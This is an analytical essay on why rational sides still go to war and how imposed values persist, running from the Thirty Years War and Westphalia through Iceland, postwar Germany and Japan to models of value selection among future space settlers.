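War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a bargaining range of settlements that both would prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls their failure to agree on one the central puzzle about war. If one side would win 60% of the stakes on average and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting, any division that gives the stronger side between 50% and 70% is better for both. In general, the range runs from p − a to p + b, where p is the first side's expected share before these losses, and a and b are the first and second sides' losses from fighting.

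Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still fight: they have private information, they cannot commit to keeping a promise, or they cannot divide the stakes.

Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting. If one expects to win 75% of the stakes and the other expects 60%, they will demand at least 65% and 50%, and no division can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%. The sides could compare what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

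Frederick accepted the Bohemian crown hoping that his father-in-law, James I of England, and other German Protestants would support him. They would not fight for his claim to Bohemia, while Ferdinand got help from Spain, Bavaria and Saxony. Fearon counts the intentions of possible allies as private information, but Frederick seems to have misled himself, which is not the kind of rational mistake Fearon is trying to explain. Private information also does little to explain why the war lasted so long, because battles show which side is stronger. It explains more if one considers each new army separately, since nobody in 1620 could have known what Sweden would do in 1630.

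Commitment problems arise when one side expects to become weaker. Suppose two sides dispute an income of 100 per decade for four decades. The first side would have a 60% chance of winning everything in a war now, but only a 20% chance after ten years. As before, a war costs each side 10% of the income still in dispute.

If the first side fights now, it can expect 240 − 40 = 200. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first decade. Its rival could then expect 240 − 30 = 210 of the remaining 300 by fighting, so the rival would concede at most 90. Waiting is therefore worth at most 190, and the first side attacks. The rival would promise it 220 in total to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. If the first side's chance of winning were going to fall only to 30%, waiting could be worth up to 220 and the two could stay at peace. This fits the finding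 in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones.

Powell extends the argument to disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, and the dispute over Bohemia was one. Seven electors chose the emperor: three Catholic archbishops, three Protestant princes and the king of Bohemia. With Frederick as king, Protestants would have had four of the seven votes, two of them his. No promise about how the Protestants would use those votes could have reassured the Habsburgs.

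The Bohemians had equally good reasons to distrust Ferdinand. A royal charter of 1609 guaranteed their freedom of worship, and he had agreed to respect it before becoming king. But he had already forced Protestants in his Austrian lands to convert or leave. In 1629, when he was winning the war, he ordered Protestants throughout the Empire to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. Even Saxony turned against him two years later. Of Fearon's three obstacles, the inability to make believable promises explains this war best.

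Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes, as religious truth seems to be, cause many wars, because the sides can usually trade money or other concessions, or take turns. Powell goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even if the sides can't divide the stakes. They could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway, which is another commitment problem.

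The diplomats who ended the Thirty Years War agreed that Catholic and Lutheran bishops would alternate as rulers of Osnabrück, and the arrangement lasted until 1802. One of the Lutheran bishops, a son of George III of Britain, was six months old when he got the post. The arrangement was very similar to letting two rival princes take turns on the Spanish throne, an idea that Fearon jokes probably occurred to nobody in the nineteenth century.

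All three explanations assume that the people who decide to fight also suffer the losses. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders gain and their subjects lose, although he thinks such wars are important. Victoria Gierok's *The Thirty Years' War and the decline of urban Germany* (2023) suggests that this division between leaders and subjects was a large part of the problem. In the 17 cities she studied, residents' wealth fell by 34% on average, and local payments for the war were at least five times as large as the Empire's war funding. Wilson blames the failure to make peace on both the difficulty of the issues and the self-interest of everyone involved.

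### The terms of Westphalia

Peace talks began in the 1640s in the Westphalian towns of Münster and Osnabrück, and the fighting continued until the delegates signed two treaties in October 1648. The treaties kept the framework of 1555 but closed most of its gaps. The table follows the translations in German History in Documents and Images.

| Issue | Augsburg, 1555 | Westphalia, 1648 |
|---|---|---|
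| Legal religions | Catholic and Lutheran | Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist |
| A territory's religion | Its ruler chose | Its ruler chose, but subjects kept the forms of worship they had in 1624 |
| Subjects who disagreed | Could sell their property and leave | Could also worship at home, attend services nearby and join guilds |
| Church lands | Lutherans kept most of what they had taken by 1552 | Went to whichever side held them on 1 January 1624 |
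| Bishops who converted | Lost their office if they left Catholicism | Lost their office whichever religion they left |
| Majority votes on religion | No rule | Forbidden |

The choice of 1624 as the normative year was a clever compromise. Protestants wanted to restore the situation of 1618, before their defeats, while the emperor preferred a date around 1630, after his victories. Diplomats could easily pick a date in between, even though no compromise was possible between two accounts of salvation.

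The Peace of Westphalia cancelled Ferdinand II's order of 1629 but came too late for the Protestants of Bohemia, whom he had defeated in 1620. His successor, Ferdinand III, also refused to apply its guarantees for Protestants to most of his own lands. *Westphalia, Peace of (1648)*, an encyclopedia article, lists the Bavarian and Austrian lands, including Bohemia, as exceptions.

From 1648, when the Diet divided along religious lines, Catholics and Protestants met separately and could decide only by agreement. The Protestant minority had asked for this at Speyer in 1529. A permanent veto can also protect people who don't deserve it. In 1758 the Protestant estates used their separate body to obstruct an attempt to outlaw Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had started a war by invading Lutheran Saxony.

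The Peace of Westphalia gave subjects much better protection against a ruler who changed his religion. When Augustus of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to be elected king of Poland, his Saxon subjects stayed Lutheran. But the treaty still let rulers expel some dissenters. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began to expel about 20,000 Protestants, and he gave those without land only days to leave. The treaty also barred toleration of any religion beyond the three it named.

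The negotiators tried hard to stop anyone from reopening the settlement. They declared all protests void in advance, including those by the clergy, and the pope's condemnation of the treaty had little effect. They also required magistrates to forbid preaching, teaching or writing that challenged the settlement. The religious terms were to last forever unless the two sides reached a religious agreement, which they never did.

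The Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", a German research centre on the peace, describes the treaties as a balance of interests in which the stronger side got its way more often. The result would probably count as chosen by Assadi's standard, because the main rulers could have accepted most of these terms before the war. That verdict is generous, given that the process killed about five million people.

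### How long the religious map lasted

The treaties remained in force until the Empire ended in 1806. No later constitution has shaped German government for as long, according to another article from Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede". The religious map outlasted the law that had protected it. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Catholic Bavaria took over Protestant areas around Nuremberg and Bayreuth. Their residents mostly stayed Protestant, although they now had a Catholic king and the rules about 1624 no longer applied.

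In *Adopting a New Religion* (2012), the economist Davide Cantoni studied how rulers first chose their territories' religion and found that territories closer to Wittenberg, where Luther taught, were more likely to become Protestant. He argues that breaking with the Church alone was risky for a ruler, but became much safer once powerful neighbours had done so. If he is right, the religion many Germans inherited depended on where Luther happened to work.

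In *Religion and Work* (2017), Jörg Spenkuch used the princes' choices after 1555 to predict the religion of people in present-day Germany. The old borders still predicted it well enough for him to compare Protestants with Catholics in this way, even though about 12 million German refugees and expellees arrived from farther east after the Second World War and often settled among people of the other religion.

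Where armies changed the official religion, the new one usually lasted too. Bavaria conquered the Calvinist Upper Palatinate in the 1620s, forced its people to become Catholic and kept the territory under the treaty. The Upper Palatinate is still one of the most Catholic parts of Germany. In Bohemia, Ferdinand and his successors expelled Protestants or made them convert. When the emperor allowed Protestant worship in 1781, fewer than 100,000 people in Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia declared themselves Protestant. In most of Germany, however, the treaty preserved choices that rulers had made long before the war.

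It is less clear that people's values lasted as long as their church membership did. In *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015), Cantoni compared the growth of 272 cities from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestantism had no effect, contrary to Max Weber's theory that it encouraged hard work and saving. Spenkuch found that Protestants now work longer hours than Catholics but earn no more per hour, and he attributes most of the difference in hours to values. Spenkuch and Philipp Tillmann also found that Catholics were much less likely to vote for the Nazis, largely because their bishops and priests told them not to. The religious map has mattered less as Germans have left both churches, and since 2022 fewer than half have belonged to either.

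### Iceland's arbiter

Icelanders settled a similar dispute around the year 1000 without a war. They had no king or army, and leading men agreed one law for the whole island at a yearly assembly called the Althing. Some Icelanders had become Christians, and King Olaf of Norway was pressing the rest to convert and holding relatives of several prominent Icelanders hostage. At the Althing, Christians and pagans each declared that they would no longer share a law with the other, and a battle seemed likely.

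The Christians' spokesman paid Thorgeir, the pagan official who recited the law, to decide for everyone. Thorgeir lay under a cloak for a day and a night. He then warned the assembly that dividing the law would destroy the peace, and before hearing his decision, both sides promised to accept it. He ruled that everyone must be baptised. As a concession to the pagans, people could still eat horsemeat, leave unwanted infants to die and sacrifice to the old gods in secret. Within a few years the Icelanders abolished these exceptions.

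Each German prince could have his own religion because he had his own territory, but Icelandic farmers of both religions lived side by side and could not divide the island this way. Thorgeir's ruling worked a little like Powell's lottery, in which both sides accept the risk of losing to avoid fighting. Pagans probably found defeat easier to accept from one of their own. The hostages and Iceland's dependence on Norwegian trade must also have made refusal look risky, so the threat of force still had some influence on the result.

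The earliest account comes from Ari Thorgilsson, a priest who wrote more than a century later. One of his main informants was a grandson of a Christian leader at the assembly, so the story may make the decision look wiser and more peaceful than it was. But Iceland did become Christian with very little bloodshed, and it stayed Christian. The change from Catholicism to Lutheranism in the sixteenth century, which the Danish king imposed, was more violent. In 1550 his officials beheaded the last Catholic bishop and two of the bishop's sons.

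## Germany and Japan after 1945

After the Second World War, the victors set out to change the values of Germany and Japan. Earlier conquerors had a poor record at this. Qin failed to make its doctrine last, and Charles V could not bring Protestants back to Catholic worship even after defeating them in battle. But West Germany and Japan became stable democracies, and people often cite them as proof that an occupier can install lasting values.

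### Purges, schools and farmland

In their zone of Germany, the Americans made anyone who held or wanted a responsible job answer 131 questions about their past. They dismissed so many Nazi Party members that they ran short of people who could manage a town or a railway, and in 1946 they handed the process over to German tribunals. The tribunals tried about 950,000 people, classing about half as "followers", who usually paid a fine, and about 1,650 as major offenders. A West German law of 1951 let most of the dismissed civil servants return to work.

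In Japan, General Douglas MacArthur governed through the existing government. He barred about 200,000 people from public life, roughly 80% of them military officers. Most of these bans ended within a few years. The Americans barred Hatoyama Ichirō in 1946, just as he was about to become prime minister, and he took office in 1954.

The occupiers had to reopen schools before they had new books. Japanese pupils inked over the militarist passages in their old ones, and some German schools used reprints of textbooks from before 1933. Changes to the school system lasted only where local people wanted them. The Americans asked German states to replace their selective secondary schools with comprehensive ones, but Bavaria and others refused. Of the occupation's reforms, Japan kept nine years of compulsory schooling but abolished elected school boards in 1956.

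Land reform in Japan was much harder to reverse. Under a law of 1946, the government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out, and sold it cheaply to the tenants. The share of farmland that tenants worked fell from about 46% to about 10%. Officials in Japan's agriculture ministry had wanted a reform like this for years, but landlords had blocked it in parliament. The occupation ended the landlords' power to block it, and the reform created millions of small owners who would have voted against anyone trying to undo it.

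Few German adults seem to have changed their minds quickly. In American surveys up to the end of 1946, an average of 47% of Germans thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out, and by August 1947 the figure was 55%. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off. The Nazi years before the war got 42%, slightly less than the empire before 1914, and the present got 2%. By 1963, after a decade of rapid economic growth, 62% chose the present. The question measures contentment more than belief in democracy, but the change in answers suggests that prosperity did more to win people over than the purges did.

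### Who wrote the constitutions

| | West Germany's Basic Law | Japan's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| First drafters | German officials and experts, then 65 delegates from the state parliaments | About two dozen Americans on MacArthur's staff |
| Time | About eight months in the main assembly | About a week for the first draft |
| Domestic sources | The German constitutions of 1849 and 1919 | A draft by a private group of Japanese scholars and journalists |
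| Changes by the other side | Military governors insisted on more power for the states | Japanese negotiators and legislators added a second chamber and some social rights |
| Amendments since | More than 60 | None |

In July 1948 the Western military governors told the heads of the German states to call an assembly to write a constitution, which had to be democratic and federal and protect individual rights. The German delegates wrote most of the rest. They copied several articles on the churches from the Weimar constitution of 1919 and tried to correct its weaknesses. For example, parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a new one, because hostile parties in the Weimar Republic could bring down governments without agreeing on a replacement. The delegates also barred amendments to the principle of democracy in Article 79(3).

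The Japanese had much less say over their new constitution than the Germans had over theirs. A cabinet committee under Matsumoto Jōji proposed only small changes to the constitution of 1889, which gave sovereignty to the emperor. In February 1946 MacArthur ordered his own staff to write a replacement. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo, drafted the article on equality in marriage. MacArthur's officials then warned the cabinet that accepting their draft was the best way to protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies wanted to put on trial.

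Matsumoto's side replied with a memorandum that cited the Weimar constitution and Latin America's presidential democracies as warnings against transplanting institutions. It compared transplanted institutions to Western roses that "lose their fragrance totally" in Japan. The Daily Economy's *80 Years After Total Surrender, Japan's Strong Institutions Still Deliver* prints extracts from the memorandum.

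The American draft of Japan's constitution had a Japanese precedent. In December 1945 a private Japanese group had proposed making the people sovereign and the emperor's role purely ceremonial, and MacArthur's staff had studied its proposal. The lower house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, approved the constitution by 421 votes to 8, a few months after Japanese women first voted in a national election. But the Diet debated under military occupation, and American censors banned any mention of who had written the draft, so the vote is weak evidence of free consent.

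### Article 9 after eighty years

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and prohibits the country from keeping armed forces. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, has wanted to revise the constitution since the party was founded. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's government was still only preparing to start the revision process in late November 2026.

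Amending Japan's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then a majority in a referendum. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* reports that the LDP won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats in February 2026, the first time since the war that a single party had won two thirds. But Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) notes that the ruling coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house. The coalition parties also disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the present wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, while its partner would delete the ban on armed forces.

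The two-thirds rule is an obstacle to revising Article 9, but removing it might not be enough. A 2025 poll found the public evenly split on revision, so an amendment could easily fail in the referendum. Article 9 is therefore both entrenched and still wanted by about half the public.

Japan has reinterpreted Article 9 of its constitution without amending it. It created the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that they could help defend an ally in some circumstances. Sakaiya reports that voters broadly support the current military build-up, even though they differ with the LDP on the need to amend Article 9. The Americans who wrote the ban on "war potential" in 1946 probably did not expect Japan to have a fleet of destroyers under the same text.

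### Imposed regimes in general

West Germany and Japan are two of more than 200 cases since 1510, as counted by Owen (2011) in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, in which a state used force to change or preserve another country's system of government. Most fall into three periods. From the 1520s to the 1680s, rulers tried to make other countries Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist. From the 1760s to the 1850s they fought over monarchies and republics, and from the 1910s to the 1980s over communism, fascism and liberal democracy. Owen thinks such contests end when countries with one system become visibly richer and stronger than the rest. But Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, points out that Owen does not examine in much detail when promoting a system by force works.

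*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten, 2013) compared countries whose leaders a foreign government had removed in the twentieth century with similar countries where this had not happened. On average, the intervention made little difference to how democratic a country became, and democracies that intervened did no better than dictatorships.

The average includes some successes. The full study, Downes and Monten's *Forced to Be Free?*, covers seventy cases and finds that sponsoring elections or other democratic reforms tends to work only in countries that are already fairly rich and homogeneous and have some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had all these advantages. Germany had been holding national elections since 1871 and Japan since 1890, and both had industrial economies. Downes and Monten treat France, Belgium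 and the Netherlands separately, because the Allies only restored democracies there that Germany had interrupted.

The famous cases can badly mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that seventy countries are invaded and ten of them have all the advantages. Four of those ten (40%) become democracies, but only three of the other sixty (5%) do. Someone who studied only the four successes among the advantaged countries would expect the next invasion to work, although the overall success rate is 10% and the rate for a poor, divided country is 5%.

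Even in the four successes, the invader may have contributed less than it seems. Spain and Portugal became democracies in the 1970s without foreign occupation, and West Germany and Japan might eventually have done so too. Downes (2023) finds in *Catastrophic Success* that, in general, changing a country's regime by force makes civil war and the violent removal of its leaders more likely.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds Downes and Monten persuasive but thinks they define their cases too narrowly, counting only the 107 since 1816 in which a foreign government forcibly removed the leader. This leaves out the peace settlement that outside powers pushed through in Bosnia, and American pressure on El Salvador's government in the 1980s. In the full data, efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy. The relationship became statistically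 weak when Downes and Monten compared only similar countries, so a few more successes could have changed the result. But Peceny also lists failures that they left out, and he suspects the omitted successes and failures would roughly cancel out.

### Waves of regimes

West Germany and Japan had the same sponsor and democratised at the same time, so they are not independent evidence. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that sudden shifts in power among leading states cause waves of similar regimes. A rising power can impose its system on weaker countries or reward them for adopting it. Other countries may copy the system because its success makes it look effective.

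In Gunitsky's examples, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), many Europeans turned to democracy after the American victory in the First World War, and to fascism when Germany seemed to be recovering well from the Great Depression. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communism on Eastern Europe, while the United States encouraged democracy in Western Europe with economic aid. In a working paper on why waves of democracy recede, Gunitsky describes their partial or total collapse as inevitable, because they reach countries that lack the institutions to sustain the new system, and many of these countries drop it once the initial pressure or enthusiasm fades.

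Edelstein objects that changes within a country can also cause international shocks. The Soviet Union lost its power partly because it was disintegrating from within, and this helped to produce the shock that Gunitsky uses to explain changes in other countries.

East Germany is the most useful comparison with West Germany, because in the same years a different victor imposed a different system on people from the same nation. East German communism collapsed in 1989, after the Soviet government had made clear it would not use troops to save its allies. American troops stayed in West Germany and Japan too, but no elected government in either country has needed their help to stay in power. Nobody can yet say how Japanese or German democracy would fare if the United States declined as suddenly as the Soviet Union did.

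### East and West Germans after reunification

Some of the values communism encouraged outlived the East German state. In 1997 a large German survey asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. On each question, people who had lived in East Germany were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say the state should be mainly or entirely responsible, after allowing for differences such as age and income.

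The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that the gap between East and West Germans' views had narrowed by 2002. They expected the two groups to have similar views after one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes their conclusion that the effects of communism are "large and long lasting".

The 2017 survey suggests that even this forecast was too optimistic. The table shows how long each gap would take to close at the pace of 2002 to 2017.

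| Whom the state should support | Years after 2017 |
|---|---|
| The unemployed | 8 |
| The sick | 98 |
| The old | 144 |
| People who need care | 208 |
| Families | The gap was no longer closing |

The longer estimates are very uncertain. On care for the sick, the gap was 9.8 points in 2017, having narrowed by 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate, 0.1 points a year, it would take 98 years to close. If the true narrowing was 3 points, it would take 49 years, and a change of 1.5 points is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in the survey. The evidence that convergence slowed is stronger. Individual East and West Germans hardly moved closer together after 2002, and most of the remaining convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. Children of East German parents were also more likely than children of West German parents to favour a strong state, even if they were born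 after reunification and wherever they now lived.

Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) object that communism may not have caused the whole difference. Before the Second World War, the area that became East Germany already had a larger working class, more support for left-wing parties and lower church attendance. The Soviet and Western occupiers also treated their zones differently before either German state existed. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

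Migration alone can create a large gap in opinion between East and West. Suppose half of the people on each side favour a strong state, and the West has three times as many people as the East. A fifth of the easterners then move west, and only 20% of these migrants favour a strong state. Support rises to 57.5% in the East and falls to about 48% in the West, a gap of more than 9 points, even though nobody has changed their mind. That is over half of the gap in 1997, although the real migrants may have differed less from those who stayed.

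There are two replies to Becker and his coauthors. The first is that the gap is larger among older people, who lived under the two systems for longer. This is not decisive, because older easterners also grew up closer in time to the prewar differences. The second, more convincing reply is that the same individuals moved closer together between 1997 and 2002. A difference unrelated to living under communism would have no obvious reason to shrink once communism ended. But this does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to communism, and higher unemployment in the East explains some of it.

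### Antisemitism over six centuries

Some attitudes have survived many changes of regime. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares these towns with others where Jews lived but nobody attacked them. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews occurred in about 8% of the towns with a medieval massacre and about 1% of the others. In the towns with a massacre, the Nazi Party also won more votes in 1928, and residents later sent more letters to an antisemitic newspaper.

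The figure for the 1920s is based on only about twenty attacks, but the other measures show the same pattern. The link was weaker in trading cities and in places that had attracted many newcomers, as one would expect if parents passed on their hatred. It is harder to explain how the hatred survived in towns that expelled their Jews and had none for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that religious plays and church sculptures that mocked Jews helped preserve it.

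*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 to examine people who went to school under Hitler. Committed antisemites were two to three times as common in this group as in the whole population. People born earlier were less antisemitic than this group, so age alone does not explain the result. Nazi schooling had the largest effect in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914.

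This evidence suggests that there were limits to what the occupiers achieved. After half a century of democracy, many people still believed what they had learned as children under the twelve-year dictatorship. West German society became less antisemitic largely because later generations learned something different.

### The statistical dispute over persistence

Research that links events centuries ago to attitudes today often has a statistical weakness, because neighbouring towns, like neighbouring squares in the simulation of empires, are not independent of one another. Suppose that in a study of 300 towns, an estimated effect is 4 times its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. A ratio above about 2 normally counts as significant. If the 300 towns contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The ratio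 then falls to about 1.3, which could easily be due to chance.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, the economic historian Morgan Kelly (2019) took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with noise, meaning random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. When he replaced the modern outcomes with noise instead, the historical causes often still seemed to predict them. He recommended that researchers report how similar the errors are for neighbouring places and run simulations with noise.

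Voth and others have defended the research by pointing out that many studies compare places within the same small region, where broad geographic patterns matter less. Voigtländer and Voth had compared nearby towns and still found that medieval massacres predicted later antisemitism. A real cause should also predict several related outcomes and have weaker effects where migration disrupted local traditions, and their results fit both patterns.

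These replies are a reasonable defence of a study with such checks, but not of the whole literature. Journals are more likely to publish a surprising link across six centuries than a failure to find one, so some of the published links are probably flukes. Comparing neighbours also doesn't rule out a third factor that differs between them. For example, a town on a trade route might have had fewer massacres and also, in the 1920s, more tolerant residents, without one causing the other.

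The problem especially affects the comparison of East and West Germany. The survey has thousands of respondents but compares only two regions, so any difference between them that predates communism can look like an effect of it. The study of Nazi schooling is less vulnerable because it compares people born in different years within the same country. Any other explanation would have to apply to those who grew up under Hitler but not to people slightly older or younger.

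## Competition among settlers of space

The United States could occupy Japan because American ships needed only a few weeks to get there. If people ever settle planets around other stars, no government will be able to send troops that quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, which takes more than four years to get from the Sun to the nearest star and roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Settlers that far apart could not hold a vote together, and a conqueror would struggle to control what it had taken. How fast each group grows might then decide which values fill most of space, so theorists often use this case to ask whether selection will determine the far future. Theorists rely on models and arguments here because nobody has settled even the Moon.

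### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled space settlement as a long series of hops. Ships or probes, which he calls seeds, grow into colonies at "oases" around stars, and each colony launches seeds towards stars farther out. He assumes nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached. Colonies may differ in how long they wait before launching seeds and how fast those seeds fly. After many hops, the only colonists still near the frontier are those whose strategy gives the highest sustainable average speed.

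Suppose that stars worth settling are 10 light-years apart and every seed flies at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. The Racers spend 5 years at each star building new seeds. The Builders spend 30 years, because they put up homes and schools first. The Racers therefore advance 10 light-years every 25 years, and the Builders advance 10 every 50. If both start from the same star, the Racers are 4,000 light-years away after 10,000 years, and the Builders have found Racers at every star they tried to settle. The Builders would still arrive second at every star if they stayed for 6 years instead of 30, although they would be only about 150 light-years behind after 10,000 years.

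Colonists who leave at once don't spread the fastest, because faster seeds need more energy and probably take longer to build, and a colony that launches one hasty seed may have no descendants if that seed fails. Colonists who want anything that slows them down disappear from the frontier. Hanson could therefore predict, without guessing what our descendants or aliens will want, which stars colonists would settle, how long they would stay and how many seeds they would launch.

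His model covers what happens behind the frontier in much less detail. A colony that already has neighbours on every side gains nothing by racing, so its people might build homes and schools after all. How much they could build would depend on what the first settlers left them. Colonists who use up a star's resources to leave sooner would win the race even if they ruined the place for everyone who came later.

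Hanson (2008) later argued that the prediction depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete, so biologists can predict much from selection alone. If settlers could agree on who owns the empty stars and enforce the agreement, Builders could take their time.

### What competition could strip away

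In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to be copied, and kept moving samples to fresh tubes. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands without the genes for infection were copied faster and took over. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) uses this shortened RNA, known as "Spiegelman's monster", to warn that as technology loosens the constraints that made human traits useful, people will be tempted to discard those traits, and anyone who keeps them may lose out to those who don't.

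The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), describes futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He imagines minds that run as software and earn barely enough to pay for their computing time. For them, art, jokes and hobbies would be luxuries. If the number of hard-working minds doubled every year while the number of music lovers grew by a factor of 1.8, music lovers would fall from half of the population to about 1% in 44 years.

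The most extreme possibility Bostrom considers is that consciousness disappears too. Minds might replace parts of themselves with more efficient software until nobody was left to enjoy what a busy economy produced. This could happen only if unconscious systems can do the same work at least as efficiently. Nobody knows whether high intelligence requires consciousness, but if it does, competition would preserve consciousness. Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which traits help future minds to multiply. Such a policy might tax minds that replace parts of themselves in this way and subsidise those that don't.

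These scenarios look far-fetched partly because people today can survive a good deal of inefficiency. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and no rival has conquered them for it. But he gives two reasons why this may not last. First, income per person cannot grow forever if there is a limit to how much wealth a given amount of resources can yield, and population growth could then push people back towards subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to weed out practices that fit it badly, but selection will have enough time to do so if technology stops changing.

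Competition could also distort a choice that people make much later. Suppose software minds compete for a thousand years and then form a world government. They could then choose their future freely, but competition would already have changed what they wanted, and they might choose something that would have horrified their ancestors.

### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman (2012) and the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that selection need not favour people who care only about expansion. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. A far-sighted altruist would therefore expand as fast as any rival and create the happy lives afterwards.

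For example, suppose three groups each start with 100 units of resources, which double every century if fully reinvested. The first group wants only to expand, so it has 102,400 units after ten centuries. The second wants happy lives and spends enough on them to lower its growth factor to 1.8 per century, so it ends up with about 35,700. The third also wants happy lives but spends nothing on them for ten centuries, so it ends up with 102,400 units, as many as the first.

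Christiano argued that evolution has not worked like this so far because animals follow drives for food, sex and safety rather than planning backwards from distant goals. The animals whose drives happened to make them multiply took over. People can plan further ahead, but they have never been able to make their children share their values, so a patient plan rarely survives for many generations. If future minds could plan well and design their successors, Christiano expected selection to favour patience above all. Just as patient investors end up with most of the money, people who care about the distant future would end up with most of the power.

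Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that strategic altruists could survive this kind of competition but doubts they would win it. Selfish people can be just as patient if they expect to live for billions of years. Corporations and armies already plan carefully, and he doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. He thinks powerful agents will probably go on helping one another because they benefit from it, but concern for animals and others who can't return the favour might disappear. Because he distrusts abstract arguments for dramatic change, his starting guess is that the mix of selfishness and altruism among the powerful will stay roughly as it is today.

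The plan to expand first also requires settlers to pass on their values without slowing their expansion much. Suppose careful settlers inspect every new colony's values before giving it ships, and this lowers their growth factor from 2 to 1.9 per generation. Careless settlers skip the inspection because they accept any powerful successors. If the two groups start with equal numbers, the careful settlers fall to 26% of the total after 20 generations and 0.6% after 100.

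A country can spread its culture further by being careless about keeping control of its colonies. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but they kept its language and much of its law, and spread both across a continent. A country that founded only colonies it was certain to control would have spread its language and law much less.

Settlers who took no care to make their successors resemble them would also be at a disadvantage, because successors unlike them in every way would not inherit even the habit of expanding. Selection would therefore favour some loyalty to ancestral values, though probably less than an altruist would want.

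How much this matters depends on how much keeping successors loyal slows growth. If inspection lowered the growth factor only to 1.998, careful settlers would still have 47% of the total after 100 generations. Software minds might manage this if they only had to copy themselves exactly and correct errors. But to keep up with rivals, they would also have to redesign themselves, and it is much harder to tell whether a cleverer successor with a different design still wants the same things. Christiano's argument looks strong if settlers can solve this problem once and reuse the answer, but weak if they have to solve it again for each new design.

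### Altruists, fanatics and everyone else

People other than altruists also care about the distant future. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists have all had a vision of how the world should be and been willing to take drastic steps to bring it about. He uses the replicator equation to show how much they could affect Christiano's conclusion.

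In his example, altruists who broadly share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population and have a propagation rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and have a rate of 1.8. The other 98.8% care mainly about the short term and have a rate of 1. In continuous time, each group grows in proportion to e^(rate × time), where e is about 2.718, so the altruists' share at time t is

0.01e^(1.5t) ÷ (0.01e^(1.5t) + 0.002e^(1.8t) + 0.988e^t)

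| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 17.0% | 69.0% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

At first, nearly everyone has a rate of 1, so the altruists grow much faster than average. As the fanatics multiply, they raise the average, which reaches 1.5 at about time 8.4. The altruists' share peaks then at just over 20%. They keep growing in number after that, but the fanatics grow faster.

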